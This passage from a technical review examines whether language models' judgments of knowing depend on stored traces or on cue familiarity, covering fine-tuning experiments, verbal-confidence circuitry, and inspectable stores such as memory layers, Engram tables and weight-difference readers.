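The judgments described so far came from a model that had not been trained to keep them up to date. Fu and colleagues also trained a model to do this. They saved copies of Qwen2.5-7B at successive stages of learning new facts and recorded which questions each copy answered correctly. Then they trained a single set of additional weight changes to make every copy predict its own success. For some questions, the right judgment was "no" in an early copy and "yes" in a later one, so a judgment based only on the question would be wrong about one of the copies.

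Training the judgment raised its AUROC after the update from 0.603 to 0.770 on questions outside the training set. In a separate small study, the AUROC stayed above 0.80 in every saved copy of the model, while accuracy changed substantially. The trained judgment therefore remained useful as the model's knowledge changed, unlike the ordinary judgment.

This is still weaker than showing that the judgment followed individual traces. Each AUROC compares different questions within one copy of the model, and hard questions tend to stay hard from one copy to the next, so a good estimate of difficulty could produce a high AUROC in every copy. A rise in *J* for a particular question when the model learned its answer would be better evidence.

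Further updates also weakened the trained judgment. Fu and colleagues taught the model facts in three rounds and kept the judgment from the first round unchanged. By the third round, its AUROC had fallen from 0.798 to 0.754, and the share of wrongly answered questions for which it gave "yes" had risen from 46% to 75%. When they retrained the judgment in each round, its AUROC stayed near 0.80, and that share was only 20% in the third round. A judgment that could detect traces in general should have worked better on new ones. The first judgment may instead have relied on signs of knowledge that held for the first set of weight changes and became less reliable after the next.

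### Judging newly learned fictional facts

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid training the judgment on the facts they would later ask about. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, introduced ESMA, a method that makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answers trivia questions and, in separate prompts, reports whether it knows the answers. A copy earns two points for a right answer it reported knowing, none for a wrong answer it reported knowing, and one point whenever it reported not knowing. The model's weights then move towards those of the copies that scored best, and the process repeats.

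They measured the judgment with

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

where *H* is how often the model says "yes" about questions it gets right, and *F* is how often it says "yes" about questions it gets wrong. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases scores 0, and one that says "yes" to 69% of the first kind and 50% of the second scores about 0.5. Unlike simple agreement between judgments and answers, this measure gives no credit to a model that always says "yes" and happens to be right most of the time.

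The new facts came from FictionalQA, a collection of questions about invented events. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions and answers, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia.

| Stage | Correct answers | *d*′ | Judgments that matched the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 0.23 | 76.18% |
| After learning the fictional facts | 51.64% | 0.20 | 53.92% |
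| After ESMA on ordinary trivia | 51.09% | 0.65 | 48.97% |

Learning the facts did not improve the model's judgment of whether it knew them, which agrees with Fu and colleagues. Practising self-judgment on unrelated trivia then raised *d*′ to 0.65. The model had never practised saying whether it knew a fictional fact, so it couldn't have memorised those judgments. Park and colleagues conclude that its judgments depend on its internal states and that cue familiarity does not explain the result.

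The experiment doesn't rule out cue familiarity in the psychologists' sense, because the fictional questions whose answers the model had learned were also questions that had appeared in its training. A model could score well by answering "yes" to familiar questions and "no" to unfamiliar ones, without detecting any answer. A better comparison would also have trained the model on the other half of the questions, equally often but without their answers.

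The last column of the table shows that the model's judgment matched whether its answer was correct on 48.97% of questions. A model that got 51.09% of its answers right and always said "no" would score almost the same, 48.91%. If every reply counted as "yes" or "no", the 48.97% figure and the *d*′ of 0.65 can both be right only if the model said "yes" to well under 1% of the questions. It would then have said "no" to nearly all the fictional facts, including those it could recall, and the improvement in *d*′ would depend on very few replies. A measure based on the probability of "yes" would be more reliable here, because it could detect a difference between known and unknown facts even if the model said "no" to both.

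The evidence that ESMA improves judgments about older knowledge is stronger. On ordinary trivia, the same model's *d*′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93, and the gain carried over to three other sets of questions and to a prompt that let the model reply "I don't know". But those facts came from pretraining, where a model tends to know more of the answers to questions whose terms it has seen more often.

Two reinforcement-learning methods that Park and colleagues tried made the model forget the fictional facts before its judgment measurably improved, so any test of this kind has to check that training the judgment leaves the facts in place.

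### Keeping the weights and changing the context

The reverse test gives clearer results. In Fu and colleagues' context experiment, *J* rose when the context included false sentences related to the question, even though accuracy fell slightly. Unrelated sentences lowered *J* from 0.60 to 0.30, while accuracy rose from 40.8% to 43.6%.

Context can also make the judgment more accurate. Fu and colleagues had a model write solutions to 440 mathematics problems, then asked it whether it could solve each problem after showing it progressively more of its own solution. The AUROC of *J* was 0.60 with only the question, 0.66 with a quarter of the solution, 0.74 with three-quarters, and 0.91 with all of it. This fits accessibility theory well, because the same weights supported a much better judgment when more of the model's work was available, although solving a mathematics problem isn't the same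 as recalling a fact.

Among the questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, *J* rose steadily with the consistency of the wrong answers, which supports the same conclusion. The average for the most consistent group is uncertain, however, because that group had only 31 of the 1,149 questions. A consistent wrong answer may also have its own trace, so this finding shows only that the judgment doesn't require a trace of the right answer.

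A judgment could depend on the trace and still be affected by misleading text. But text with no bearing on the answer could halve this judgment, even though Fu and colleagues had trained it to follow the model's changing knowledge.

### The same name in different models

Asking different models about the same names offers another comparison, since their weights differ, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how widely language models recognise people, tools, events and other named things. Their score, NameRank, is the share of 36 models that can state a specific, correct fact about the name beyond what the prompt supplied.

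They then showed three of these models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,350 pairs of names and asked which one they knew more about. They used each model's choices to rank the names. These rankings had correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 with NameRank, but between −0.09 and 0.04 with how well the same model had described the names it knew. The three models' rankings had correlations of 0.90 or 0.91 with each other. Li and Shi conclude that the models' self-reports reflect how famous a name is in general, not what each model knows.

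The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Li and Shi had only one description of each name from each model, and its score depended partly on how much detail the reference answer contained. They warn that these scores don't measure how deeply a model knows one name compared with another. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could therefore have produced a ranking that hardly matched the scores. The name explained 56% of the variation in whether a model recognised it, and the model explained only 9%. This agreement between models is also ambiguous, because models trained on similar text should know similar things.

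The most informative pairs are the few (14 to 69, depending on the model) in which the model knew the less famous name but not the more famous one. The models claimed to know more about the more famous name in at most 9% of these pairs. They declined to choose in 35% to 64%, compared with 10% to 20% when fame and knowledge agreed. Fame evidently made the models less willing to rely on what they knew, but they did not simply follow it. In 684 comparisons of an invented name with one the model knew, a model preferred the invented name only once.

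### The missing experiment

None of these experiments separates the trace from all the other changes that usually come with learning a fact. Learning also makes the question about the fact more familiar, exposes the model to the name more, and gives it an answer to retrieve. A decisive experiment would add or remove the fact while holding exposure constant, and then interfere with the answer separately.

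Invented names make this possible, because the experimenters control everything the model reads about them. The names have to resemble real ones, or the model could recognise them as odd strings. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that generates names from the letter patterns of real ones and discards any that match existing names or words. The names being compared also need equal exposure, which real and invented names usually don't have. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports how often names appeared in the Pythia models' training text. Depending on the kind of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name zero to two times.

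The experiment could then proceed as follows.

1. Start with two identical copies of a model and several hundred invented people, divided at random into two groups.
2. Teach the first copy the birthplaces of the first group, and the second copy those of the second group. For everyone else, train each copy on equally many sentences that mention the person and the word "birthplace" but name no place.
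3. Ask both copies whether they know each person's birthplace, and record *J* for every name. Neither copy should have practised this judgment on any of the invented people.
4. For each name, subtract *J* in the copy that never learned the birthplace from *J* in the copy that did.

Each name is its own control, so differences between names cancel out. Both copies have also had equal exposure to the name and the terms of the question. If the average difference between their judgments is zero, the judgment depends on exposure or on something else the copies share. If it is positive, learning the fact affected the judgment, but the effect could still come through the retrieved answer.

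Refusals would be a poor substitute for *J*. In 2,520 answers about athletes, many of them obscure or invented, Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged answer. A readout of the activations at each layer has a different problem, since it could detect a signal that the model doesn't use.

To separate the two routes, the researchers would remove the answer from the activations of the copy that learned the fact and insert it into the activations of the copy that never learned it.

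| Weights | Answer in the activations | *J* if based on familiarity | *J* if based on the answer | *J* if based on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact learned | Yes | High | High | High |
| Fact learned | Removed | High | Low | High |
| Fact not learned | Added | High | High | Low |
| Fact not learned | No | High | Low | Low |

The second and third rows are decisive because the answer and the trace don't match in them. If the judgment drew on both, the results would be intermediate, and the size of each effect would show how much the answer and the trace each contribute.

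Removing the answer is the hardest step. The layers that add the birthplace may also add a separate signal that the birthplace is known. If the researchers replaced all the activations at the name, they would remove both, and the judgment would fall even if it relied on the separate signal. They would have to remove only the directions that distinguish one birthplace from another, and leave those that all known birthplaces share. Retrieval leaves useful information at several depths, so they would have to do this at every layer. To check the result, they could ask the model to choose from several places. If it still picks the right one more often than chance, some of the answer remains.

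The training needs controls too. Random weight changes of the same size, like those Anand used, would show how much the judgment shifts when a model changes without learning anything. Testing on facts that neither copy learned would show whether training made the model more willing to say "yes" in general. Testing the models' other abilities is also essential, because three of the five combinations of model and editing method that Anand tested reduced the model to guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though all the edits succeeded.

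The same models could also provide a closer equivalent of Hart's experiment. Davidson and colleagues found that when models were next trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce invented facts sooner than the ability to recognise them. If *J* stayed higher for names whose birthplaces the model could recognise but no longer produce than for the same names in the copy that never learned those birthplaces, the model would have something like a feeling of knowing, and familiarity could not be the cause. Removing the remaining fragments of the answer would then show whether the feeling came from them or from the trace.

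## Stores that can be inspected without recalling a fact from the weights

A fact in ordinary weights has no entry of its own for a monitor to check, but some other stores do have entries: the record a model keeps of the current conversation, the lookup tables in some recent models, and changes to the weights that researchers save separately from the model. These stores come closer than ordinary weights to what trace-access theory assumes, but each falls short in a different way.

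### The context as a memory

When a model processes a token, each attention layer computes a key and a value there and keeps both for the rest of the session. At a later position, the layer computes a query *q* and blends the cached values *v*ᵢ according to how well their keys *k*ᵢ match it:

output = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, with *a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the keys. The cached keys and values are activations, but they last as long as the conversation, so they can be the trace of something the model learns from the prompt. If a user mentions that a meeting is on Thursday, the weights don't change, and the model can answer a later question about the meeting only because of the cache.

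The layer compares the query with the keys before it uses any value, so a match does not depend on the values. The weights depend only on the differences between the dot products, so they do not show how well the query matched any key. Suppose the cache holds fact A, with key (1, 0) and value +1, and fact B, with key (0.6, 0.8) and value −1. Ignoring the division by √*d*, the query (0, 1) has dot products of 0 and 0.8 with the two keys. The query (−0.8, 0.6) has dot products of −0.8 and 0, so it matches neither, yet both queries give weights of 0.31 and 0.69 and an output of −0.38. A model could learn to avoid this with a dummy entry that has a fixed score and a value of zero. When nothing else matched, the dummy would take most of the weight and the output would be small.

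Cached entries also overlap in content, because the entries for later tokens come from activations that already contain information from earlier ones. Deleting the entry for "Thursday" might therefore leave the day of the meeting in the entries for the next few words.

### A cached judgment

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that models use this cache to store judgments about their own answers. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions. They then gave it each question with its answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating its confidence, and a final colon, after which it had to state the rating. The model could work out its confidence at the colon, or work it out at the line break and look the result up later. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so nothing the model computes there can depend on that request.

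To locate the confidence, they steered the model at one position and layer at a time, using the direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence trials. Steering changed the stated confidence most at layers 21–25 for the line break and at layers 30–35 for the final colon. It had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first word.

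The line break might hold the content of the answer rather than a judgment of it. To check, researchers replaced its activation with one from a trial about a different question. An activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. These shifts peaked at layer 26 and were larger than the disruption from swaps between trials with the same confidence.

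They also traced the route by blocking attention between positions. When the colon could not attend to the question or answer, the rating changed in only about 10% of trials, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break made no difference either, possibly because the more than one hundred tokens in between passed the information along. With a much shorter prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, mainly at layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, mainly at layers 22–28.

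Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't work out the confidence from scratch at the colon. The result with the longer prompt calls for some caution, because information about the question and answer could still reach the colon through the tokens in between when the direct route is blocked. The swaps are stronger evidence that the model reads a stored judgment.

That judgment reflects more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures of that probability explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while a readout at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was no better at identifying right answers than the tokens' average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

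This is direct access in the causal sense, since changing the stored item changes the report while the question and answer stay the same. But the item is a verdict on an answer the model has already given, and its trace is in the cache rather than in the weights that store the fact. If the verdict is mistaken, a model that reads it perfectly will repeat the mistake. The experiments don't show whether the weights that store the fact influenced the verdict other than through the answer.

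### Memory layers

A memory layer gives the weights something like the cache's structure. It replaces an MLP layer with a pool of slots, each with a key and a value learned in training. The layer computes a query from the running activation, finds the few slots whose keys match best, and blends their values as attention does. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced an efficient design, and *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) extended it to much larger memories.

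Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow, so each key is a pair of half-keys. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys each give about a million pairs. The layer finds the best matches in each list and then compares only the combinations of those matches. On factual questions, a model with 1.3 billion ordinary weights and 64 million slots came close to a 7-billion-weight model trained with ten times the computation.

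A slot can be found and changed without running the model, but it does not correspond to a fact. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) looked for the slots that a model used both for a question and for every paraphrase of the fact that answers it. They typically found 100 to 500 slots per fact. They found 169 for the name of the cat in the TV series *Rising Damp*, although updating 25 slots was enough to teach the model the answer.

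Facts in slots are still much easier to keep apart than facts in ordinary weights. In one experiment, a model learned 1,000 facts through updates to only the slots that each new fact used heavily and ordinary text seldom used. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts.

The memory layer always selects the same number of slots, and their weights always add up to 1, so it cannot signal that nothing matched. The version that Berges and colleagues recommend also has a gate that scales the output, but this depends only on the incoming activation, not on how well the keys matched. Poor matches might produce a blend of unrelated values that later layers could detect as unusual, but those layers would still be relying on the output of a retrieval.

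### Engram

DeepSeek's Engram module finds its entries from the text itself. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe three steps.

1. **Addressing.** At each position, the module takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. Eight hash functions turn each sequence into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables.
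2. **Lookup.** It fetches those rows and joins them into one vector, *e*.
3. **Gating.** One matrix turns *e* into a key and another turns it into a value. The module compares the key with the running activation *h* to get a gate between 0 and 1:

*α* = σ(norm(*h*) · norm(*W*ₖ*e*) / √*d*)

Here "norm" rescales a vector to a standard length, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The module multiplies the value by *α*, applies a minor smoothing step, and adds the result to the running activation.

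Large models now use this design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights in two Engram modules, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes similar tables in another family. The tables hold much of these models' knowledge. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables to zero, and its accuracy on questions about mostly obscure people and things fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The model still gave well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts. Each prompt contained 15 worked examples, which encourage a model to answer, so we can't tell how it would have responded if asked whether it knew the answer. These models would suit that experiment because researchers can erase many facts without changing any other weights.

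### Detecting an empty or irrelevant row

Engram fetches rows for every sequence, whether or not training stored anything useful about it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash distinguishes about 99,000 tokens for these lookups, which makes nearly 10 billion possible pairs. Each table has about 16 million rows, so about 600 possible pairs share each row. Two pairs that collide in one table will seldom collide in the other seven, so the joined vector usually still distinguishes them. But for a pair that never occurred in training, Engram fetches whatever training on other pairs left in those rows.

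Cheng and colleagues designed the gate to suppress such rows, because their keys should match the context poorly. The gate in effect measures how well a row fits the context. Chen and colleagues tracked the rows for "a good" across different sentences. Their measure of gate strength, a sum of squared gates, was 57 times as high in a phrase about the key to a good holiday as in one about a good and clear reason. The rows were identical, so this difference can't reflect the strength of a trace.

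The gate also does not show whether a row is empty. If every row fetched is zero, the key is zero too, and the formula gives a gate of 0.5. This does no harm, because the value is also zero, but 0.5 is higher than the gate of some rows that helped. When the model correctly answered a question about the novel *The Pianoplayers*, the gates at the title's distinctive word were only 0.20 to 0.26.

Chen and colleagues found a way to compute the gate before reading most of a row. They stored each row as a rough version, with about one bit per number, plus corrections. Gates computed from the rough version correlated at 0.989 or higher with the original gates, so the system could use them to decide which corrections to fetch. This resembles a monitor that checks a trace before a search reads it. However, the rough version already contains most of the content. Without any corrections, the model answered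 48.5% of the questions correctly, which preserves about nine-tenths of the tables' contribution. The gate therefore uses partial information, as in accessibility theory.

A gate can do even less if it doesn't take the row as input. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) built two small models whose gates depended only on the running activation. The gates almost closed during training, and deleting 1.77 billion table weights from the larger model barely changed its predictions. Vollmer suggests that collisions made the rows too noisy and that earlier layers already did the same work. The gates may also have contributed, because they could not let through a good row and block a bad one in the same context.

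A small experiment by Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, comes closest to Hart's two stages. Lin gave each of the most common sequences its own row, using a hash function that never maps two of them to the same row. The function also returns a row number for any other sequence, but that number is meaningless. The model therefore stores a fingerprint with each row, a short code calculated from the sequence assigned to it. The model reads the row only if the fingerprint matches the current sequence, and otherwise uses the ordinary tables.

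The fingerprint shows that an entry exists without revealing its content. But Lin chose the sequences by counting them in the training text before training began, so a match shows only that the sequence was common, regardless of what training later stored in its row. A judgment of knowing based on a match would therefore rest entirely on cue familiarity. The fingerprint also didn't improve the model's predictions, but the model was trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about large models.

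### Reading weights from outside

A third approach is to analyze the weights from outside the model. The simplest method multiplies a value vector from an MLP layer by the matrix that normally turns the last activation into token scores, then lists the top-scoring tokens. Geva and colleagues used it to find the words that individual value vectors promote. The method needs no prompt, but it yields words rather than facts. A value vector that promotes "Canberra" could contribute to any sentence in which that word is likely.

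Recent methods try to describe a whole change to the weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 changes to a model, each making it bring up a particular topic whenever a prompt contained a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make any of the changed models name its topic. On 100 changes it had not seen, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5. Asking the changed models directly, without the adapter, led to guesses that scored 1.21. A second adapter recovered the headline behind a set of news stories that a model had learned, but an adapter trained for one of these tasks was essentially useless for the other.

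Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, ran a harder test. They taught copies of Qwen3-14B either a fact or a way of behaving, and kept only facts that the model could answer questions about after training but not before. They then added each resulting weight change to a second model, the Reader, and asked it, without hinting at the subject, what had changed. They counted a change as recovered if any of 100 attempts described it correctly. On changes it had not been trained on, the Reader recovered 16% of the behaviours and only 2% of the facts.

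Facts are probably harder to reveal because a change that stores one mainly affects inputs that overlap with its key, and a question that doesn't hint at the subject barely overlaps with it. A change in behaviour affects many inputs, so a general question is more likely to reveal it. The news adapter's task was easier for a similar reason, since its question asked for a news headline and the models had learned their stories in response to a request for a short news story.

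Both methods also depend on running the changed weights on a prompt, so they are closer to recall with a vague cue than to reading a file. One of the Reader's training tasks resembles Hart's monitor. The Reader was given zero or random changes and had to reply that nothing had been learned. If it could reliably tell new changes of this kind from trained ones, but couldn't name the facts in the trained ones, it would be detecting that something was stored without retrieving what. But random changes also differ from trained ones in their general structure, so the Reader might reject them without being able to detect that a fact is missing.

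An outside reader's success doesn't show that the model itself can access the information. The models that Goel and colleagues changed contained enough information to identify their topics, but could hardly report them until the researchers added an adapter trained on thousands of labelled examples. The adapter used the models' own computations, so a small amount of training was enough to let them report the information. These outside readers also need a separate copy of the change, which nobody has for a single fact from pretraining.

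A model that inspects its own weights may have no advantage over an outsider that inspects them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures in a conversation and edited the weights responsible, which raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. Anything the model learned by inspecting its weights had to reach it through its context, so another model given the same information could have used it in the same way. Larger models had already edited smaller ones.

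### What a monitor of this kind would need

The stores differ from ordinary weights on each of the four assumptions behind trace-access theory.

| Store | Is a trace a separate item? | Is it there when unused? | Does it have a strength? | Can a check detect it without its content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | No, facts share weights | Yes | Only as a response to a cue | Possible in principle, not shown |
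| Cached keys and values | Partly, since later entries can repeat earlier ones | Yes, for the session | Only as a match with a query | Yes, from the key |
| Memory layers and Engram | Partly, since facts share slots or rows | Yes | Only as a match with a query or context | Only with an added check, such as a fingerprint |
| Saved weight change | Yes, if it taught only one fact | Yes | Its size, a poor guide to its effects | Perhaps |

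Matching a key or fingerprint is the easiest check to build, but the key or fingerprint can remain after the content is gone, like an entry in Koriat's disk directory. If someone erases a cached value and leaves its key, the key still matches. The process that writes or erases content therefore has to update its key or fingerprint too. The result of the check also has to reach later layers as a separate signal. In Engram, the gate only scales the value, so a weak gate on a large value can have the same effect on all later computation as a strong gate on a small one.

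An engineer could add such a signal to a lookup table by giving each row a marker that turns on when training writes to that row. If facts share rows, the marker would show only that training had stored something in the row, perhaps about another subject. It would identify a particular fact only if that fact had its own row, which takes far more weights than overlapping storage.
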